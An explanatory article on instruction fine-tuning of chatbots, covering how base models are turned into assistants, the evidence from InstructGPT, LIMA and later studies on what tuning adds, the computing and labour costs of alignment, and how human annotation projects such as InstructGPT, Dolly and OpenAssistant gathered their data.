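# Instruction fine-tuning in chatbots: why it takes so much human labour and how automation changes the cost of alignment

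## What instruction fine-tuning is and which costs are at issue

Instruction fine-tuning (IFT) is one of the steps developers use to turn a language model into a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. They take a model that can already write fluent text and train it further on pairs of instructions and answers, so that it answers a request instead of just continuing the text. Many papers call the same step supervised fine-tuning (SFT). For the first chatbots, people wrote most of the pairs and judged the trained model's answers. Models now do much of this work. It is hard to tell whether this has made it cheap to get a model to behave as its developers intend, partly because "cost" can mean at least three things here.

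### From continuing text to answering

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A base model is a language model that has been trained only to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the procedure. This procedure does not treat a question as a request for an answer. On the web, a question often appears in a list of other questions, and a model that predicts such pages well will continue the list. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives the example of a base model that receives "What is the capital of France?" and continues with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy.

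Lambert gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large base model from Meta, the opening words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model named George W. Bush, then drifted to the governor of Florida, an executive order, a gambling law and a note on the calendar for 2009. The Allen Institute for AI trained that base model further to make Tülu 3 405B, which named Bush, added his dates in office and stopped.

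In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) gave OpenAI's base model GPT-3 a French prompt asking for a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 produced three more requests for stories. When they asked what a list in a piece of code was for, it wrote four multiple-choice options, although over repeated tries it answered about half the time. They chose the prompts to illustrate this behaviour, so the examples do not show how common it is.

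The base model often has the knowledge already but does not answer reliably. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) described the further training as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had. This training used less than 2% of the computing and data of the original training, which OpenAI considered too little to teach the model much that was new.

### One training example and one update

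A model takes in a single sequence of tokens, so to train it on the instruction "What is 2 + 2?" and the answer "2 + 2 = 4.", the developer has to join the two texts and mark which is which. The rules for doing this are called a chat template. In the format that OpenAI (2025) published for its gpt-oss models, the instruction becomes a message made up of an opening marker, the word "user", a separator, the question, and a closing marker. The answer follows as a second message, which has an opening marker, the word "assistant", a label for text that goes to the user, a separator, "2 + 2 = 4.", and a marker that means the answer is complete. The format also has a place for working before the answer, and three further roles: one for general settings, one for the instructions of whoever builds a product on the model, and one for the results of tools.

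When someone uses the trained model, the chat program formats their question in the same way and ends the text just after the word "assistant". The model still continues the text, but after this training the most likely continuation is an answer followed by the closing marker. The program stops when it reaches that marker.

The answer in such a pair is a demonstration: a text that shows the model what it should say to a given instruction. Training needs a number for how far the model is from producing it. Write the instruction's tokens, markers included, as $I_1, \dots, I_m$ and the answer's tokens as $C_1, \dots, C_n$. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, state the usual loss as

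$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log P(C_j \mid I_1, \dots, I_m, C_1, \dots, C_{j-1})$$

Each term in the sum is the penalty for one token of the answer. The penalty is about 0.1 if the model gave that token a probability of 0.9, about 0.7 if it gave 0.5, and about 4.6 if it gave 0.01. The instruction's tokens serve as context but add no penalty, a practice known as prompt masking. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) writes this as a factor of 1 for every token of the answer and 0 for every other token. In a conversation of several turns, a developer may count all of the assistant's replies or only the last.

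In each update, the training program runs a batch of examples through the model (256 for OLMo 2, an open model that Lambert describes). It works out whether slightly increasing each of the model's parameters would raise or lower the total penalty, then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers it. This makes the demonstration's tokens slightly more probable after that instruction. The steps are smaller than in the training of the base model, by a factor of 30 in OLMo 2's settings, to preserve what the model has already learned. Because the update doesn't compare the demonstration with a better or worse answer, it makes a mistake in the demonstration more probable in the same way as a correct sentence.

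Masking is a convention, and some experiments do better without it. Shi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B with the loss on the instructions as well as the answers. They measured the win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge, in this case GPT-4, prefers one model's answer to another's. On a set of 13,533 examples with long instructions and short answers, the win rate rose from 4.4% to 9.8%. They also expected gains on small datasets, but on LIMA, which has 1,030 examples, the win rate stayed at 33%. In *Improving Multilingual Math Reasoning for African Languages* (2025), a run without the mask scored 39.4, compared with 38.7 with it. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) treats the usual loss as one setting of two weights, 0 for the instruction and 1 for the answer, and argues that full weight on answers can lead the model to overfit to stock patterns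 of response.

The usual setting affects the cost of the data because a developer can take instructions as they come, for instance from a product's logs, but every answer has to be worth imitating.

### The place of the step in post-training

Post-training is all the training done on a base model. IFT is normally the first stage, and preference training is the second. Preference training uses preference data, which records which of two or more answers to the same instruction a judge preferred. In the classic version, the judges are people. Their choices train a reward model, which scores answers, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score higher. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The third stage is reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers.

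IFT comes before preference training because judges cannot usefully compare answers from a model that replies to questions with more questions. Unlike IFT, preference training works on whole answers and lowers the probability of bad ones. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a later open model, describes this order for both the instruct and reasoning versions, but it also describes reinforcement learning that starts directly from the base model. IFT is therefore customary but not strictly necessary for every kind of ability.

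Training recipes have grown considerably. According to Lambert, the standard recipe when ChatGPT was released used about 10,000 instruction examples, mostly written by people. In 2024, Tülu 3 used about a million, mostly generated by models, followed by about a million preference pairs and a short run of reinforcement learning on roughly 10,000 prompts. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, went through fine-tuning on over 100,000 worked solutions, long reinforcement learning, more fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples, and a final round of reinforcement learning. In 2026, several developers fine-tune one general model, train specialists from it for separate fields, and then merge the specialists' skills into a single model.

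Researchers disagree about how much instruction data a chatbot needs. The LIMA paper proposed that a model learns almost all its knowledge before post-training and that alignment mostly teaches it which format to use, so a small set of examples should be enough. Lambert grants that a few thousand examples can change a model's manner and raise its scores on chat tests. He denies that this carries over to harder abilities, and points to base models that learn long chains of reasoning through reinforcement learning and then improve across many tests. If LIMA's hypothesis were right, the cost of writing answers would hardly matter, because a handful of careful writers could supply enough.

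### The work that someone has to do

Four jobs in this pipeline need a person or an automated substitute. The first is inventing or collecting instructions that resemble what users will ask. The second is writing the demonstrations, which takes knowledge of the subject as well as time. The third is comparing answers for preference training. The fourth is checking quality at every stage, which means discarding wrong or duplicate examples, correcting the guidelines, and testing whether the trained model has improved. Graders often work from a rubric, a written list of criteria for judging an answer.

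A model can do part of each job that people do in instruction fine-tuning. Synthetic data is training data that a model has written or labelled, wholly or in part. Distillation is training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. AI feedback is a model's judgement of answers, used in place of a person's. According to Lambert, in *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-training Methods*, model-written demonstrations have largely replaced human ones, but leading developers still regard human preference data as a competitive advantage, and tests of a model's quality still need human judgement as a reference point.

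### Three meanings of cost

The first cost is making the data, which includes wages for writers and judges, the staff who recruit and supervise them, and fees for any model used in their place. The second is computing, which Ouyang and colleagues measured in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work done in a day by a machine that performs a million billion operations a second. Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days. Fine-tuning it on demonstrations took 4.9, and the reinforcement learning that produced InstructGPT, the forerunner of today's chatbots, took 60, so the two steps together used less than 2% as much computing as the original training.

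*Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, an essay from inside OpenAI's alignment work, makes a rough guess that InstructGPT's whole development cost 5–20% as much as GPT-3's, counting researchers, code, human labellers and computing. The computing figures leave out trial runs, but the gap between them and the total suggests that people and engineering made up most of the cost. The essay adds that most of this effort does not depend on the model's size and can be reused in later rounds. The process took about nine months for GPT-3, and about three once the data and code existed.

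Computing's share of the cost has since risen, and Lambert expects the trend to continue. DeepSeek used about 147,000 graphics-processor hours for R1's reinforcement learning, roughly 5% of the 2.8 million it used for the base model. Replacing human writers with models does not reduce the computing cost, and generating long synthetic answers adds to it.

The third cost is lost ability. Training that makes a model more helpful or safer may also make it worse at translation or reasoning. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines this alignment tax as the pretrained model's score on a general set of tests minus its score after safety training. *SAVeR²* (2026) applies the same idea to reasoning but measures the loss from a model that has already learned to reason, so the two measures can give different figures for the same finished chatbot. The Alignment Forum's *Alignment Tax*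 extends the term to developers' time and extra computing, which hides the difference between a one-time expense for the developer and a weakness that every user meets. It is clearer to keep "alignment tax" for the loss of ability on other tasks, and to use "cost of alignment" for the labour, money and computing needed to make a model behave as intended.

The alignment tax is sometimes zero or negative. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), small models lost ability on a wide range of tests after RLHF, but models of 13 and 52 billion parameters did better on questions without worked examples and as well as before on questions with them. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which moves part of the alignment work into the base model's training data, reports an average loss of 2–4 percentage points, with knowledge and instruction-following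 nearly unchanged. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) finds no grounds for assuming that a loss is unavoidable and recommends that developers measure safety and usefulness together. A cheap dataset may weaken the model, so savings on labour have to be weighed against this third figure, the loss of ability.

### Three claims and the evidence for them

A common account of chatbots makes three claims. The first is that instruction fine-tuning (IFT) drove their success. The most direct evidence on this comes from comparing the same model with and without IFT, provided the comparison separates IFT from the preference training that usually follows. Lambert, for example, credits ChatGPT's success to RLHF, a form of preference training. The second claim is that IFT is expensive because people must write and judge the examples. The evidence on this comes from annotation projects' records of headcount,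 hours and pay, and from what developers disclose about their spending.

The remaining claim, that models can do this work and so make alignment cheap, needs more kinds of evidence than the other two. Experiments with model-written data and model judges can show whether models can replace human labour at all. Comparisons at equal cost can show whether using models is the better use of a budget, and studies of their faults can show whether errors or lost ability later offset the savings. Developers' own accounts show what they choose when their product depends on the result. In experiments, model-made data costs about a hundredth as much per example as human-made data, yet developers' spending on human experts has gone up.

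## Controlled comparisons of models with and without instruction tuning

OpenAI's comparison of GPT-3 with InstructGPT is still the central test of how tuning affects a model's usefulness. Ouyang and colleagues started with GPT-3 at three sizes (1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters). They fine-tuned each model on human-written demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, trained a reward model on people's rankings of answers to 33,000 prompts, and ran reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts. They then compared untouched GPT-3, GPT-3 with worked examples placed before the user's prompt, a model tuned only on demonstrations, and the finished InstructGPT. Contractors judged the models' answers to prompts from customers whose data was not used in training.

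The contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size in 85% of comparisons (±3 points), and to GPT-3 with the worked examples in 71% (±4 points). The examples were a fair baseline, though the search for them was short. Two of the researchers spent an hour each trying out prompts, then used the reward model to choose the best one. The contractors also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, with or without the examples. On tasks such as summarising a given text, InstructGPT made up information in 21% of answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

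Most of the test prompts came from people who were already using early InstructGPT models, which could have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. Ouyang and colleagues therefore repeated the test on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, and the results hardly changed. A second group of contractors, who had produced none of the training data, gave similar rankings. The results still come from one company's customers and judges. Many of those customers came off a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees, and the judges agreed only about 73% of the time.

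These gains took little extra computing. Training on the demonstrations used 4.9 petaflop/s-days and reinforcement learning used 60, compared with 3,640 for training GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on alignment was more cost-effective than training a larger model. Reinforcement learning lowered scores on several academic tests. Mixing in some of GPT-3's original next-token training recovered much of the loss, but InstructGPT still trailed GPT-3 on translation and two reading-comprehension tests.

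### What demonstrations and preference training each added

The 85% figure covers both steps together, so it can't by itself show that IFT made the difference. Two further comparisons help to separate the steps. One compared the finished InstructGPT with the demonstrations-only model. The other compared the demonstrations-only model with versions of GPT-3 that Ouyang and colleagues tuned on about a million examples each from FLAN and T0, two large collections of academic language tasks rewritten as instructions. *Are Humans Evolved Instruction Followers?* (2026) summarises earlier work on FLAN, which showed that a model tuned on many such tasks can do well on unfamiliar ones, sometimes better than a larger untuned model.

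| Comparison (all models 175 billion parameters) | Share won by the first model |
|---|---|
| InstructGPT against GPT-3 | 85% |
| InstructGPT against GPT-3 with worked examples | 71% |
| InstructGPT against demonstrations only | 73.4% |
| FLAN model against demonstrations only | 29.8% |
| T0 model against demonstrations only | 26.8% |
| InstructGPT against FLAN model | 78% |
| InstructGPT against T0 model | 79% |

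When the contractors rated answers on a scale of 1 to 7, the FLAN and T0 models scored about the same as GPT-3 given worked examples. If those three are roughly equal, the model trained on demonstrations would win about 70% of comparisons against GPT-3 with the best prompting. The model trained on preferences won 73% of comparisons against the demonstration model, so the two training steps would have improved the answers by about the same amount.

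The estimate is rough because win rates from separate comparisons don't combine exactly. Multiplying the odds for InstructGPT over the demonstrations-only model by the odds for that model over the FLAN model predicts that InstructGPT would beat the FLAN model 87% of the time, but the contractors preferred it 78% of the time. The steps were also not independent. OpenAI used the reward model's scores to choose which demonstrations-only model to keep, so preference data had already helped that model a little. Reinforcement learning then started from the demonstrations-only model, and no run applied it to raw GPT-3.

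The academic collections did worse despite having far more examples. Ouyang and colleagues attribute this mainly to the mix of tasks. Classification and question answering are common in academic datasets because they are easy to score automatically, but they made up only about 18% of customer requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. This suggests that the contractors OpenAI paid were supplying something that free public datasets did not contain.

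### ChatGPT's launch as a natural experiment

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. According to Thompson (2022), in *GPT-3.5 + ChatGPT*, it had a million users within five days, while GPT-3 had taken up to two years to reach that number. Heaven (2023), in *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here's where it came from*, reported for MIT Technology Review that some estimates put it at 100 million users two months after launch. Its builders did not expect this popularity. In Heaven's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, OpenAI's Sandhini Agarwal describes it as a "research preview" of technology then two years old, and Liam Fedus recalls that the team did not want to oversell it as a fundamental advance.

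The launch is informative because close relatives of ChatGPT were available and had not caused any such rush. In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) said it trained ChatGPT with the same methods as InstructGPT but collected the data slightly differently. Trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. OpenAI mixed these conversations with the InstructGPT data, which it converted to dialogue, and then ran several rounds of preference training. The base model came from the GPT-3.5 series, which had finished training in early 2022.

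Two other models from that series help narrow down the causes. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly*, davinci-002 had supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and highly rated model answers, and the newer davinci-003 had RLHF. A better base model could explain why ChatGPT outdid GPT-3, but not why it outdid davinci-002. Preference training is harder to rule out, because davinci-003 appeared at about the same time as ChatGPT and had little time to attract users first. Neither model had ChatGPT's dialogue data or its free chat page.

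The dialogue data improved the answers, at least in the example OpenAI chose to publish. When asked about Columbus coming to the US in 2015, InstructGPT wrote that he was very excited to be there, while ChatGPT replied that he died in 1506. Ouyang and colleagues had listed accepting false premises as a weakness of InstructGPT, and suspected that their training prompts contained too few questions of this kind.

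Access seems to have mattered at least as much. The Verge (2024) reported that about 10% of the early testers used the chatbot every day, by Fedus's recollection, and that two of them, both company founders, talked to it for 12 to 16 hours a day. The team later took this as a sign that people would keep using it, though it gave little indication that 100 million would. A controlled comparison would need an untuned GPT-3.5 on the same free page. That model would probably have put most visitors off, given how GPT-3 responded to plain questions. So tuning was very likely necessary for ChatGPT's success, but it doesn't explain why this tuned model became so popular when earlier ones had not. The launch is consistent with Lambert's view that RLHF deserves the credit, but it can't confirm that view because the interface, the price and the data all changed at once.

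### The view that tuning draws out what the model already knows

Tuning takes so little computing that it may add little that is new. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested this in *LIMA* by fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 examples, with no preference training. They took 750 examples from web forums and how-to articles, wrote 200 themselves in a uniform helpful tone, and drew the other 50 from an academic collection. Crowd workers then compared the model's answers to 300 new prompts with those of commercial systems. They rated LIMA's answer equal or better in 65% of comparisons with OpenAI's davinci-003, 58% with Google's Bard and 43% with GPT-4, so they preferred GPT-4's answer more than half the time. Zhou and colleagues also graded 50 of LIMA's answers by hand, rating half of them excellent and failing six.

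In smaller experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model, more varied questions and better answers raised the scores, while adding more examples of the same kind might not. The model could hold a conversation without having seen one in training, and training on 30 hand-written dialogues greatly improved this ability. It was less reliable on safety, giving a safe response to only 6 of 10 prompts with malicious intent when the training set included 13 relevant examples.

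LIMA's hand selection of examples may not have been essential. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) took the 1,000 longest answers from Alpaca, a set of 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model. With GPT-4 as judge, a Llama-2-7B model trained on these won 46.3% of comparisons against one trained on LIMA's data and lost 28.3%.

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, examined the effect of tuning token by token. They had a tuned model answer 1,000 prompts, then checked how its base model would have ranked each token the tuned model chose. The base model ranked the same token first in 77.7% of positions and among its top three in 92.2%. The tokens that differed most were stylistic, such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry", and the differences shrank as the answer went on. However, the base model was always given the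 tuned model's text up to that point. An opening "sorry" turns the whole answer into a refusal, after which the base model may well rank every later token first, so a small share of changed tokens can amount to a large change in behaviour.

Lin and colleagues then tried to do without fine-tuning. Their method, URIAL, places a general description of a good assistant and three model question-and-answer pairs before the user's question, 1,011 tokens in all. On their own test, scored out of 5, mostly by GPT-4, this raised the base model Llama-2-7B from 2.90 to 4.33, just short of the 4.47 that Meta's tuned version received. Mistral-7B with URIAL scored 4.63, ahead of the official tuned model's 4.44. It also answered correctly that Facebook had changed its name, while the tuned version answered that it had not. But the three examples copy the layout and tone of ChatGPT's answers, so the method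 relies indirectly on earlier preference training even though it changes no weights. Lin and colleagues expected tuning to remain necessary for work such as coding and mathematics.

If IFT draws out existing knowledge, it should be a poor way to add more. *Learning or Self-aligning?* (Ren, Cao and colleagues, 2024) tested this with multiple-choice questions in medicine, history, engineering and law. The researchers first used prompts with worked examples to find out which questions a base model could answer. They then trained models either on questions it had got right or on questions it had got wrong, paired with the correct answers. Models trained on the familiar facts scored 11 to 15 percentage points higher on average. That gap could simply reflect easier questions, so a second comparison, which used only the questions the base model had got wrong, is stronger evidence. Models trained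 on the base model's own wrong answers still outperformed those trained on the correct answers, by 5.3 points on questions from the same source and by 7 to 10 on other tests.

Supplying the missing fact within the question removed much of the harm, raising the average score from 35.6% to 42.8%. A mixture of data that agreed and disagreed with the model's knowledge usually did better than data that agreed completely. Ren and colleagues concluded that the model's knowledge needs to stay consistent through training, although in one of the three models they analysed the correlation was too weak to be significant. These findings all come from multiple-choice questions, which make it easy to check what a model knows, but OpenAI had given a similar warning in ChatGPT's launch post that the ideal answer depends on what the model knows, not on what the person writing the demonstration knows.

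### Objections to the elicitation view

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) argued in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* that LIMA's tests measured style. They fine-tuned the base model Llama-3-8B on either LIMA's 1,000 examples or 1,000 worked problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The LIMA version solved 14.7% of the test problems and the GSM8K version solved 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared the two models' answers to those same problems, it preferred the LIMA version 84.4% of the time. Such preferences are a poor guide to ability, which weakens every result above that rests on an overall preference score.

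The three researchers also sorted the models' mistakes by type. Formatting errors mostly disappeared after 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling as the data grew, and accuracy rose roughly as a power of the number of examples. All three did the work at Scale AI, which has supplied human annotators to OpenAI, so they had an interest in finding that more data helps. But the mathematics scores come from checking answers against a key, which leaves little room for bias.

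URIAL's results also looked weaker on an established test. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, used MT-Bench, in which a model answers a question and then a follow-up, each scored out of 10. The base version of GPT-4, which OpenAI gave them access to, scored 7.96 on first questions and 5.04 on follow-ups with URIAL, while the tuned GPT-4 scored 8.96 and 9.03. Llama-3-70B showed a similar gap. The tuned models also had preference training, so the gap is not the effect of IFT alone.

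A fairer comparison gives both methods the same examples, in the prompt for one and as training data for the other. Zhao and colleagues did this with sets of examples ranging from 3 to 4,000. The two methods were almost equal on first questions when the data was high-quality, but fine-tuning was clearly better on follow-ups. URIAL struggled partly because its examples included no follow-ups. Adding them raised the second-turn score of Llama-3.1-8B from 5.31 to 6.44.

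The method of choosing tokens also affected the scores. When the program always took the most probable token and penalised repetition, the base model Mistral-7B scored 6.61 on first questions with no examples, against 7.00 with URIAL. More random settings greatly lowered the base model's scores but barely affected the tuned model's. So one benefit of tuning is reliability, because the base model can often produce a good answer but a product has to do so nearly every time.

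### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Much of this dispute turns on what "superficial" means. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, proposed to measure it as a length. For a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with weights $\theta$, they define

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P} \{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

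The measure is the length, in bits, of the shortest program $P$ that reaches the target score when it can use the model. The program might include a prompt, compressed training examples or a small set of extra weights, all of which count towards its length. If a short program is enough, the model already held most of what the task needs. No one can compute the exact minimum, so the researchers report the shortest programs they found.

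A program of only 4,358 bits, about the length of a paragraph, brought the base model of Olmo 3 32B to 72.2% on GSM8K. One of about 151 kilobytes brought it to 78.4%, and much larger programs barely improved on that. This explains Raghavendra and colleagues' result without contradicting LIMA's, since a little information produces most of the gain and the last few points may need far more. Post-training shortened the programs. The base model of Olmo 3 7B needed about 5 million bits to match its best score on GSM8K and 25 million on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that can be checked automatically. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits scored little better. The post-training data included training material for both tests, which may explain part of this drop.

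Vergara-Browne and colleagues count only the finished program and leave out the work of finding it, which is part of the cost of alignment. A thousand good examples may take up little space but still take skilled people weeks to write.

Other recent work suggests that the balance differs between abilities. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) isolated the part of alignment that changing only the model's output layer can reproduce. That part was large for safety and for avoiding toxic language, but it did not cover everything, especially in reasoning. Vergara-Browne and colleagues object that this method misses other short ways of adapting a model. In seven pairs of base and tuned models, *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) found that an internal direction linked to explaining by analogy was already present in every base model. Pushing the Gemma-2 base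 models along this direction produced noise instead of analogies, while the Qwen-2.5 base models could use it, which points to differences in their original training. *Automatic or Controlled?* (2026) reports that instruction tuning changes how a model processes repeated information, which is evidence against the view that tuning changes only style.

Instruction tuning can also hide an ability. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) found that base models beat their tuned versions on GSM8K when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning but gave no worked examples. For Llama-3-70B, the gap was as large as 32.67%. With worked examples, the tuned models matched or outperformed the base models. Base models also did better on MedCalc, a test of medical calculations. Whether a base model or its tuned version scores higher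 can therefore depend on the style of prompt.

### What the step contributes before reinforcement learning

In 2022, training on demonstrations was a large part of turning a model into an assistant. Today reinforcement learning plays the "predominant role" in frontier alignment, including reasoning and agents, according to *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026). IFT often serves to get the model to a point where reinforcement learning can work. *ACLArena* (2026), which trained agents in several stages, found that without IFT, reinforcement learning on search tasks left the model producing fewer validly formatted actions and more truncated answers. The main gains in ability came from reinforcement learning.

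*PEARL* (2026), on turning word problems into optimisation models, reports a similar pattern. Reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model Qwen3-8B was unstable and gave poor results. Models that already had instruction tuning could go straight to reinforcement learning. An extra round of fine-tuning on the task hardly changed their average score, though it raised the result on the MAMO-C test from 63.96 to 76.57. The need for a first stage probably depends on the base model, since Olmo 3's developers ran reinforcement learning directly on theirs. IFT may also no longer be the only way to teach a model to follow instructions, as *RLSR* (2025) reports better instruction following from reinforcement learning with a supervised reward.

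The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) concludes that the role of IFT depends on how the examples relate to what the model can already do. The examples make a behaviour reliable if the model can nearly produce it already; otherwise, they may introduce a way of solving problems that the model would not have found by itself. *Entropy-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning via Adaptive Self-Distillation for Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the first effect in DeepSeek-R1, saying that a small set of good reasoning examples activated an ability the model already had. The same paper also lists large-scale injection of knowledge among IFT's uses, which fits poorly with Ren and colleagues' results.

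This new role changes what counts as good data. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a model that scores higher after fine-tuning can perform much worse than an initially weaker one after both undergo identical reinforcement learning. The paper attributes this to the demonstrations coming from a different source than the answers the model produces and learns from during reinforcement learning. Giving more weight to demonstrations that suit the later stage raised results on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, by up to 30 percentage points when the model had eight attempts at each problem. A developer who judges demonstrations only by scores right after fine-tuning may therefore pay for the wrong ones.

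## Records of how people write instruction data

OpenAI's contractors supplied what a million academic examples had not, and the company kept unusually full records of how they worked. One of the sample prompts that Ouyang and colleagues published is a request for a short story in which a bear goes to the beach, makes friends with a seal and returns home. They invented it to resemble real customers' requests. Following it through the process shows how much work people had to do before a model could learn from such a request.

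### One request through InstructGPT's process

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write its instruction data, through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. In a screening test, candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked model answers and wrote replies to delicate prompts. Ouyang and colleagues looked for about 75% agreement with the researchers on flagging and ranking, and a score of about 6 out of 7 for the replies, but treated these as soft limits. Candidates also listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech, because OpenAI wanted the team as a whole to cover many groups but could not legally hire by demographic group. It kept the team small so that researchers could stay in close contact with people doing the job full-time.

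A customer would have typed the bear prompt into Playground, OpenAI's web page for trying out its models. OpenAI dropped prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt, took at most 200 from any one user and filtered personal information out of the training set. At the start of the project, customers rarely sent GPT-3 plain instructions, so OpenAI had little to collect and the contractors wrote three kinds of prompt themselves. For "plain" prompts, they made up any task they liked, aiming for variety. For "few-shot" prompts, they wrote an instruction and several worked examples. They based "user-based" prompts on uses that people had described when applying for access to OpenAI's models.

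A contractor who received the bear prompt then wrote the story, or skipped the prompt if the user's intention was very unclear. This stage produced the roughly 13,000 training examples for fine-tuning. Contractors had written 11,295 of the prompts, and customers 1,430. The total overstates how many tasks people thought up, because OpenAI turned one few-shot instruction into several training examples by drawing different sets of its worked examples. Demonstrations for contractors' own prompts averaged 38 tokens, and half had 18 tokens or fewer, about one sentence. Demonstrations for customers' prompts averaged 88 tokens.

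For the comparison stage, models wrote between four and nine versions of the bear story. A contractor scored each version from 1 to 7, ticked boxes for faults such as ignoring the instruction or giving harmful advice, and then ranked them all. By reading the prompt once and ranking the versions, the contractor produced six pairwise comparisons from four versions, or 36 from nine. Customers supplied about four-fifths of the 33,000 prompts at this stage.

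OpenAI's written guidance defined helpful, truthful and harmless answers and gave examples of each. Under the version used for the final evaluations, a reply to a customer's email could not invent a prior engagement, but an email to Socrates could make up its own context. For borderline cases, contractors were to ask themselves which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant. If they were still unsure, they asked in a shared chat room, where the researchers answered. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that these answers made the model follow the researchers' preferences as well as the contractors'.

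Two screened contractors judging the same answers agreed 72.6% of the time. Carelessness probably doesn't explain the disagreement, because the researchers themselves agreed only about 73% of the time in an earlier project on summaries, a much narrower task. A second group of contractors, whom OpenAI hired without the screening test for sensitivity to harmful text, agreed slightly more often, at 77.3%, so passing the test did not ensure agreement.

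The usual remedy for disagreement is to have several people judge each pair. OpenAI had only one contractor label most comparisons, to save money. A simple model gives an idea of what it gave up. Suppose that each pair has one right ranking and that each contractor finds it independently with probability $p$. Two contractors then agree with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

and an agreement rate of 72.6% implies that $p$ is about 0.84. A majority vote of three contractors would be right about 93% of the time, for three times the labour. For a bear story the supposition is doubtful, since two readers may simply like different stories. Extra labels would then reveal how far tastes differ, which may be useful to know but doesn't make any single label more correct.

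### Three open projects

Other organisers tried to get similar data from volunteers, students or their own staff. For *Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022), 88 researchers and students contributed 1,616 language tasks, each with a definition of about 57 words and examples of right and wrong answers. Many of the tasks came from existing datasets, so the contributors mostly wrote instructions and seldom wrote new answers. Even so, one or two experts reviewed each submission, which took four to six rounds over several days on average before it was accepted. If each submission held one task, that comes to roughly 6,500 to 9,700 rounds of review.

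Databricks, a business software company, had a legal reason to have people write its data. It had trained its first Dolly model for $30 on examples written by an OpenAI model, and OpenAI's terms forbid using such text to build a competitor. According to Stephen's Lighthouse's *Free Dolly* (2023), which reposts the company's announcement, more than 5,000 employees wrote a replacement set of 15,000 pairs, about three each, in March and April 2023. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that Databricks ran the effort as a contest. Databricks says in its description of the dataset that it kept the guidelines short to get more people to finish, and that this may have made the work less rigorous.

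OpenAssistant was larger and relied on volunteers from the public. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes how the organisers split each conversation into small jobs: writing a prompt, replying as the user, replying as the assistant, labelling a message and ranking replies. Even volunteers who left after one job contributed something usable. Volunteers earned points for each job, and earned more for an assistant reply if others later ranked it highly. Moderators had a "Trollboard" that listed the people others had complained about most.

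| Project | People | Time or effort | Output | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | About 40 paid contractors | Full-time work, with four to nine answers to rank per comparison prompt | About 13,000 demonstration prompts and 33,000 ranked prompts | Screening test, chat room, usually one label per comparison |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | 88 researchers and students | Several days of review per submission | 1,616 tasks with instructions | Automatic tests, expert review, crowdworkers' comments on English tasks |
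| Dolly 15k | About 5,000 employees | About two months | 15,000 pairs | Short guidelines, edits by colleagues |
| OpenAssistant | Over 13,500 volunteers | 625,000 small jobs | 69,614 assistant replies and 91,829 user messages | Ratings, rankings, moderators |

### Why the work is hard to speed up

At OpenAssistant, writing questions was easier than answering them. So many volunteers wanted to write opening prompts that the organisers ran a lottery to choose which prompts to continue. Of the 66,497 conversations in the released data, 52,159 contained only an opening prompt and 10,968 were complete. Replying as the assistant took longer because volunteers often had to look things up, though many said they enjoyed this task most.

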